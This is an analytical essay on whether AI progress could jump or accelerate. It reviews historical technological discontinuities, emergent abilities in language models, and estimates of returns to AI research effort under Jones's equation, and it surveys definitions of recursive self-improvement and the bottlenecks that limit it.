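The history of technology offers more examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to chess program ratings. The researchers collected cases that looked discontinuous, found measures with historical data, and calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate each jump represented.

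They found 63 events that produced 88 jumps of at least ten years. Only ten produced a jump of a century or more that was also robust, meaning clearly outside the earlier trend.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
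| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
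| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. This is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) says that they chose cases without a formal procedure and that the sample is probably heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked separately at 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12, and assumed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' tests. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which the author thought might still be too high.

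These percentages cover long stretches of history. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the rate at about one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years. At that rate, a given trend has about a 2% chance of such a jump in twenty years. But these jumps account for 14% of the progress in the trends. That share may be the better starting point for estimating how much of the progress toward AGI will come in jumps, since AI can progress as much in a few years as some of these technologies did in centuries. The choice of cases probably makes both the rate and the share too high.

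Before the study was complete, AI Impacts had called the base rate "extremely low". Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

Several of the jumps came from crossing thresholds rather than from a single missing insight. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record ocean liners of 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the Atlantic. By 1919, when planes had enough range to cross without stopping, they were about four times as fast as the liners. Range and speed had both improved gradually, but speed didn't count until planes could make the crossing. Grace thinks people could have predicted the similar jump from missiles by watching rockets get faster. AI could produce the same pattern if it is already much faster than people at a job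 but still makes too many mistakes to do it alone.

Nuclear weapons look more like what Yudkowsky has in mind, because they used a new source of energy. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of the same weight of TNT. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, which is weak evidence for the argument about guns, that value jumps less than technical performance. Grace also found 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, and only 0.7 for all other measures. A broad measure of AI's usefulness should therefore jump less often than a narrow feature.

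Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. One was the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, where the trend before AlexNet was only two years long.

Some of the large jumps would have surprised people less than the table suggests. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, points out that the second cable performed about as well as other good telegraph cables of its day. A sensible forecaster in 1865 would have asked when a normal cable would work, instead of extrapolating from earlier records. The ship *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

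Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery in the table and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation, but if the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a sign of further fast progress.

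### Emergent abilities in language models

Language models allow a more direct test of whether scale alone can cause a jump. Developers train models of very different sizes in much the same way, so if a larger one suddenly succeeds at a task smaller ones fail, neither a new idea nor AI's help with the research explains it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then did much better. Wei's group couldn't predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results. The paper also notes that strict scoring might hide gradual improvement.

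Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this their main explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* On a large set of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for nearly right answers. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, scores rose smoothly with model size.

A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get all of them right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time, because 0.8²⁰ is about 0.012. At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. On a graph of completed tasks, this modest improvement in accuracy per step would look almost like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

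This doesn't make the second graph wrong. Someone who needs a working computer program has little use for one with 19 correct steps out of 20. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The smoother graph still helps people see the change coming.

Later work found that scoring rules explain many of the jumps but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their *loss*, which measures how badly they predict text. On several tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. This remained true with scoring rules that give partial credit. But loss falls smoothly as models grow, and scores rise gradually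 after the threshold, so these results look more like a change in the rate of improvement than a jump.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found another reason why multiple-choice results are hard to forecast. A model's score depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, so a forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale.

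### Jumps and bends in recent data

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at the time was 0.50%. The foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The foundation measured the last score with its Standard harness, the software it uses to connect models to the test when comparing them like for like.

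This looks like a jump, but Grace's measure can't be used to calculate its size, because the benchmark was new and had no earlier trend. Whether progress sped up also depends on the scale. In percentage points, it sped up sharply, from about 30 points in four months to nearly 33 in six weeks. But the ratio of points scored to points missed roughly tripled each month in both periods, so on that scale progress was nearly steady. Three results are too few to show which scale is right.

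GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context. That 37-point difference is larger than the gain from July to September. Because the model was the same, this is the closest example in these data of a last missing part, but it comes from a single benchmark.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows no jump over the same months. Epoch AI scores the best model of August 2025 at 150 and the best of September 2026 at 167, an increase of about 16 points a year. The earlier trend was about 15 points a year, so scores reached 167 only a few weeks earlier than they would have on that trend.

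Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the index's top score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. If the faster rate held until September 2026, the score was by then a little more than two years ahead of the old trend. This is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires, and the lead built up gradually rather than in one step.

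In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, and thought Yudkowsky expected it to move through quickly. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit a quick passage better, although the best system on the Standard harness is still below human level. The index fits Christiano's view better, but it would also have looked smooth so far if the missing part is something nobody has found yet.

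## Returns to research effort

Even if no single discovery causes a sudden jump in AI capabilities, AI could improve very quickly by doing AI research. Better AI would add to the research effort, which would lead to still better AI. But researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so each further improvement may take more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

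The central question of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is how much ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself. He calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Suppose an AI makes itself 10% better in a month, and the improved version then looks for the next improvement. If it gains 11% the next month and 12% the month after, progress is accelerating. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before, the AI never gets more than about 21% better than it started.

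A year later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the same idea as a ratio. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power", the skilled effort put into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort doubles while recalcitrance triples, progress slows by a third. The ratio is a clear way to think about the problem, but neither quantity has a unit. More recent models use an equation from economics that researchers can try to fit to data.

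### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine, according to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit it. For AI software it reads:

*A′* = *d* · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, so doubling *A* halves the computing power developers need to get the same result. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. *A′* is the speed at which *A* increases, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *d* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

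The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Two teams may try the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's results, so twice as many researchers usually achieve less than twice as much. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which puts the growth rate on the left:

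*A′*/*A* = *d* · *L*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate by 29%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot make again: removing duplicated text from training data, and balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from.

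To keep the growth rate steady, labour has to keep increasing. Each doubling of labour offsets the slowdown from λ/β doublings of software efficiency, *A*. This ratio is *r*, the *returns to research effort*. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2, so efficiency can double 1.2 times for each doubling of labour without its growth slowing. When labour grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so *r* is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

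### The threshold at which research speeds up

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount of computing power available to run it, *C*, stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into the equation gives:

*A′*/*A* = *d* · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. Each doubling of *A* doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but harder ideas divide it by 2^β. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. If *r* is below 1, AI keeps improving, but ever more slowly in percentage terms. This assumes full automation, and the loop is weaker if people still have to do an essential part of the work.

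In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes the same model as *A′* = *kA*^*r*, so his *r* is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Progress still accelerates when *r* is above 1, but the two values usually differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. They are equal only if β is 1 or if λ equals β, in which case the ratio and the exponent are both 1.

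Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter and presumably would whenever that brought larger gains.

### Two cases

The table shows how long each doubling of software efficiency takes in two invented cases. In both, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

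| Doubling | β = 0.5, *r* = 1.2 | β = 0.8, *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| Third | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 9.7 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 9.1 | 20.9 |
| All five | About 52 | About 81 |

When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates, but too slowly to call it an explosion. Software takes more than four years to become 32 times as efficient, and by then progress is only 41% faster than at the start. Progress takes over 13 years to become ten times faster. When *r* is 0.75, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, but software still becomes 32 times as efficient in under seven years.

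So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how strongly. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 0.87 times as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster after about seven years instead of 13.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much, and it could be far shorter than a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run about 20 million full-time AI researchers if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that OpenAI has capacity for about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day and that one researcher's daily work takes half a million tokens. It could be too high or too low by a factor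 of ten.

In the second case, with *r* at 0.75, suppose that labour increases a thousandfold on the day AI takes over. By Jones's equation, progress immediately becomes about 63 times faster (1,000^0.6 ≈ 63), and the first doubling takes six days. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but about seventeen doublings still occur in the first year. A value of *r* below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a huge burst of progress before the slowdown becomes noticeable.

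### Limits on working in parallel

Seventeen doublings in a year would make software more than 100,000 times as efficient. This is hard to believe, and the most likely problem is the term *L*^λ, which has no upper limit. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, imagine infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under Jones's equation, they would make infinite progress almost at once. In reality, they would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

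The economist Phil Trammell develops a different equation in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). As Ho and Whitfill describe it, the current quality of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve. A simple formula with this property is *A* · *R*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is software quality and *R* is research effort. If *A* is 100, raising *R* from 100 to 10,000 increases the rate of progress only from 50 to 99, and no amount of effort can raise it above 100. The limit rises as *A* does, so progress can still compound, but a sudden large increase in the number of researchers has much less effect.

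This seems closer to how research works, but the equation is harder to fit to data. Nearly all the published estimates use Jones's version, which probably exaggerates what would happen in the first months after AI takes over research.

### Estimates from other industries and from AI

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If efficiency doubles every two years and effort every three, *r* is 1.5. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues used this method in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development had needed substantially more research labour over time to maintain the same rate of progress.

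This shows only that β is above zero, which does not rule out an intelligence explosion. A field whose efficiency doubles every two years while its research effort doubles every ten has an *r* of 5, even though it needs more and more researchers. Acceleration depends on whether difficulty increases faster than AI labour would.

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for computer chess from the history of Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have improved since before 2013. They tracked how the computing power it needed to play at a given strength fell over time, allowing for random fluctuations and for a jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Their estimate is 0.83. Chess has unusually good records because each version of the program has a strength rating, whereas most of AI has only an average rate of improvement. But a chess program is narrow software and may not be a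 good guide to language models.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimated *r* at 1 to 4 by comparing how quickly efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates software progress after AI has automated AI research, with computing power held constant. Its central value for *r* is 1.2, which comes from computer vision.

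Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error). They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort. Because they had only an average growth rate for software, they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9.

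The most recent estimate, by Tadepalli, mainly concerns the efficiency of *running* AI, since this determines how many AI systems can do research on a given number of computers. Better software has cut the computing power a model needs for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates based on training and settles on an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

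| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
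| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and Ho and Whitfill's are 90% intervals. Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values well below 1. The estimates aren't fully independent, since Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, for example, comes partly from Ho and Whitfill. In Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the inputs over the published evidence, *r* is above 1 in 56% of cases.

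Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of effort for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.7-fold. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, as its share of the budget suggests, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 0.96. Measuring effort by counting papers had given 1.89 for the same field, so changing the measure moved the estimate from above the threshold of 1 to below it. They add that if experiments need computing power that AI labour can only partly replace, a simple correction would cut all their estimates to about a third of their value, below 1.

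### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if *r* stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central values after full automation and nothing else limited progress. They average the results for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current pace. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last. After about eight and a half doublings, or 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today.

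The weak point in this calculation is the λ of 1.40. Jones introduced λ to allow for duplicated work, so it should be no higher than 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but they hope the ratio of λ to β is still about right even though the data can't determine the two separately.

That hope may be reasonable for deciding whether progress accelerates, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same *r* of about 1.39 but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. With Tadepalli's *r* of 1.07 and a λ of 0.6, it would take more than twelve years. A company might adapt its plans to any of these, but the difference between 17 months and twelve years matters a great deal to a government that needs several years to pass a law.

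The calculation could also underestimate the speed of progress, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any burst of progress from a sudden increase in the workforce. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, since software can't improve beyond physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

### What past data can't settle

Research effort and software efficiency have both grown fairly steadily, so their growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 fits the data exactly as well as a λ of 1.2 with a β of 1. To tell these apart, researchers would need data on how progress responded when effort rose or fell sharply.

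Often the data aren't even enough to show that research effort affects progress. Erdil and colleagues think any serious measure of effort should explain progress better than an equation in which effort has no effect (λ = 0), but they often couldn't find one that did.

It is also unclear whose effort to count. Language models use "residual connections", a way of linking the layers of a neural network that computer vision researchers popularized, but a count of papers on language would miss that work. A count of all AI papers would include much work that never helped language models. If OpenAI's efficiency gains owe a lot to universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, the true growth in effort was lower and *r* is higher. For example, if effort only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, *r* would be 1.6 instead of 0.96.

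Bloom's group had the same trouble with older technologies. They wanted to include the price of artificial light, which has fallen for centuries, but left it out because they couldn't put together a record of all the relevant research, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

The figures for efficiency are no more certain. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, but the range is still far too wide to give a useful value of *r*.

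Past estimates may also be too high because the data come from a period when developers were adding computing power very quickly. Some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when there is plenty of computing power for training and much smaller ones when there is little. Some of the gains attributed to software might therefore disappear if computing power stopped growing. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, which would make them too low.

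Better AI may also be worth more than a larger number of AI researchers. Tadepalli objects that Jones's equation implies enough first-year computer science students could always outdo Alec Radford at AI research, which is implausible. If a slightly smarter AI can make discoveries that no number of weaker copies could, the returns to making AI smarter may be very high. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute (the combined effect of better software and more hardware), so measuring progress by intelligence could lower *r* instead.

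Even a good historical estimate might not apply after automation. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, but the AI workforce could grow that much within months or years. Economists have tested Jones's equation on growth of a few percent a year, and there is little reason to trust its exponents at such faster rates.

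### Experiments and company records

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and propose experiments. One would control which algorithms and training data go into each model, to measure how much improvements in each contribute to progress. If most past progress came from better data, they would consider an intelligence explosion driven by software alone less likely, though AI might also help to produce good data. Another experiment would randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much they achieve. They would also test whether improvements discovered in small models still work in large ones. If so, much of the research could be done with experiments that need little computing power.

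These experiments would mostly test the assumptions around *r*. Measuring λ would require varying the amount of labour, for instance by giving the same problem to groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand AI researchers with the same computing power. A result from a small problem might still not hold for the largest models, and few organisations could afford to repeat the experiment at full scale. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubts that the experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and would rather study what still prevents AI from doing particular research tasks.

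AI companies could provide some of the missing figures without any experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The rate of efficiency progress would probably help most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software alone could set off an intelligence explosion, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

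## Recursive improvement and when it accelerates

Estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, describe a world in which AI does all AI research, but people still do much of it today. Improvements also arrive in rounds, because somebody has to build and test a better system before it can help with the next one. Both facts affect when AI research would start to accelerate and how smooth the acceleration would be.

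### Good's argument by premise

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines. In the passage Ord quotes, Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

It is fairly safe to infer that a machine far better at design than the people who designed it could design a better machine, unless their design was already close to the best possible. An intelligence explosion doesn't follow from the premises, which leave open how much better each machine is and how long it takes to design.

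Progress can keep slowing down even if every machine designs a better one, as Good expected. Suppose the first successor takes a year to design and each machine is 10% better than the last, but improvements get harder to find so quickly that each design takes 20% longer than the one before. After ten rounds, or 26 years, the machines are 2.6 times as good as at the start. The next ten rounds take another 161 years.

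Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. Ideas may get harder to find, or progress may hit a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process because nothing else can replace it. Chan and colleagues list four frictions of this kind: diminishing returns to research, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time. The estimates of *r* mainly concern diminishing returns.

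An intelligence explosion also doesn't require a machine as capable as the one Good described. An AI that is worse than the best researchers at many tasks could still do enough of the work to speed up progress, so the acceleration could begin before any machine meets his definition.

### What "recursive self-improvement" can mean

Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, and it now has several definitions. Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, distinguish them in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. All of them involve feedback in which AI helps make better AI. Some people use the term for any such feedback, others only when it makes growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI does the work entirely on its own.

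Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives one of the strictest definitions of recursive self-improvement, which requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet. On the loosest definition, it has been happening for at least ten years, since Ord's examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks. So two people could agree about everything AI does in a laboratory but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

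Cunningham's group avoids the term and separates four ideas instead:

| Idea | Meaning | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Better AI helps to make better AI. | Whether it helps enough to matter |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' without their help, at the same cost. | Whether progress speeds up |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress speeds up even with human researchers and hardware held fixed. | How strongly, and for how long |
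| Growth to infinity in finite time | Capability passes every finite level before some date. | What would stop it in reality |

The paper calls the last of these an "intelligence explosion". Chan's group uses the phrase in its more common and much weaker sense, to mean years of progress happening in months.

None of the first three ideas implies the next. If *r* is below 1, progress would slow in percentage terms even if AI did all the research. Progress can accelerate without full automation, if the share of the work left to people shrinks fast enough not to hold back the rest. Full automation may be possible and still not happen, for example if regulators require people to stay involved or companies are slow to change how they work.

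### How strong the loop has to be

Suppose AI software becomes 1% more efficient. If the absolute efficiency gain researchers make each month also rises by 1%, the percentage growth rate stays the same. Growth accelerates only if the monthly gain rises by more than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen by tracing the two ways higher efficiency affects later improvements.

One path is direct. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder, whoever does the research. The other path, which they call the *core feedback loop*, goes through capability: more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. Progress accelerates if

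(effect of efficiency on further improvement) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on further improvement) > 1

Each effect is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises the monthly gain by 0.5% directly and raises capability by 2%. If each 1% of capability raises the monthly gain by 0.3%, the loop adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, for a total of 1.1, and progress accelerates. If each 1% of capability raises it by only 0.2%, the total is 0.9, and growth slows despite the feedback.

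The effects of the steps in the loop multiply, so a weak effect at one step weakens the whole loop. For example, a far more capable AI might hardly speed up research if people had to spend weeks checking each of its ideas.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently derives a closely related threshold. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an infectious disease. It is the extra research productivity that an improvement creates, divided by the rate at which further improvements get harder. Above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade.

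In the basic version of Burtsev's model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. Just above the threshold, the effects of a self-sustaining loop grow so slowly at first that the change would be hard to tell from an ordinary good year.

### The first calibration

To see how close AI research is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging from past data, a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to the index. They assume that efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. A threefold gain in efficiency must then lead to at least a threefold rise in research effort, or progress will slow. Each of the seven points therefore has to make research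 about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have had to become 15% more productive when its staff switched from 4.7 to 4.8.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting about four times as much output with AI as without it. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold rise.

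Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it measures what people get done rather than total research effort, which also depends on computing power. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If *r* were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, each point would need to add only about 8%, and the 9% estimate would be enough. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation is decent evidence that the loop was too weak on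 average over this period, but it doesn't rule out the loop crossing the threshold soon.

Forecasters gave a similar answer before most of these data existed. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert saw a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predictions.)

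### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

The loop only needs AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues call such abilities *narrow* and contrast them with the *broad* capabilities that matter for the wider economy. An AI could become much better at making training code run faster while its ability to manage a hospital improved no faster than before. Efficiency would then accelerate without economic growth accelerating to match.

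They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, partly because of data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this by letting models produce their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. Much of AI research suits the same method, because an AI can change some code, run it and measure the result. In biology, it may have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment.

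Narrow and broad acceleration are not fully separate. Progress on tasks that a computer can check would extend to much of software and mathematics as well as AI research, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy. A narrow system might also discover a general improvement, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that makes the acceleration broad.

AI will probably help with some parts of AI research much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that step comes to need a tenth of the computing power, the total falls from 100 units to 55, making the process 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total to 50.5, a further gain of only 9%. However much AI improves this step, the other still uses 50 units, so the whole process can't become more than twice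 as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *growth spurt*, in which the loop is above the threshold for a period and then the neglected part limits further progress. A spurt can also end because little is left to gain. Software that already gets half the theoretical maximum out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

AI has improved quickly at this kind of work in one of Anthropic's tests. With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But the test has a fixed goal and an automatic check, and a spurt of progress is most likely to come and then run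 out on tasks like that.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty have modelled this as apple-picking. As Tadepalli describes their model, AI can pick apples up to a certain height, and there are plenty of AI pickers. Once the apples within reach are gone, adding pickers no longer helps, and further progress requires AI that can reach higher.

### Tasks that stay with people

If AI can do 90% of the tasks in a research project and people have to do the rest, the people can all move to those remaining tasks and finish the project up to ten times as fast. If every task is essential, even unlimited AI can't speed the project up further. Economists call this a Baumol effect, where the slow tasks increasingly determine the overall pace as the other tasks get faster.

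Tadepalli builds a model around this problem. He allows extra work on one task to make up partly for too little on another, which raises the ceiling in the example from ten times to about 370 at his central value. At any given level of automation there is still a ceiling. For AI progress to accelerate with human staff and computing power held fixed, two conditions must both hold:

- AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, so that the ceiling keeps rising. Tadepalli calls this *capability*.
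- AI must also do each automated task with less and less computing power, so that the same computers can do more research. He calls this *efficiency*.

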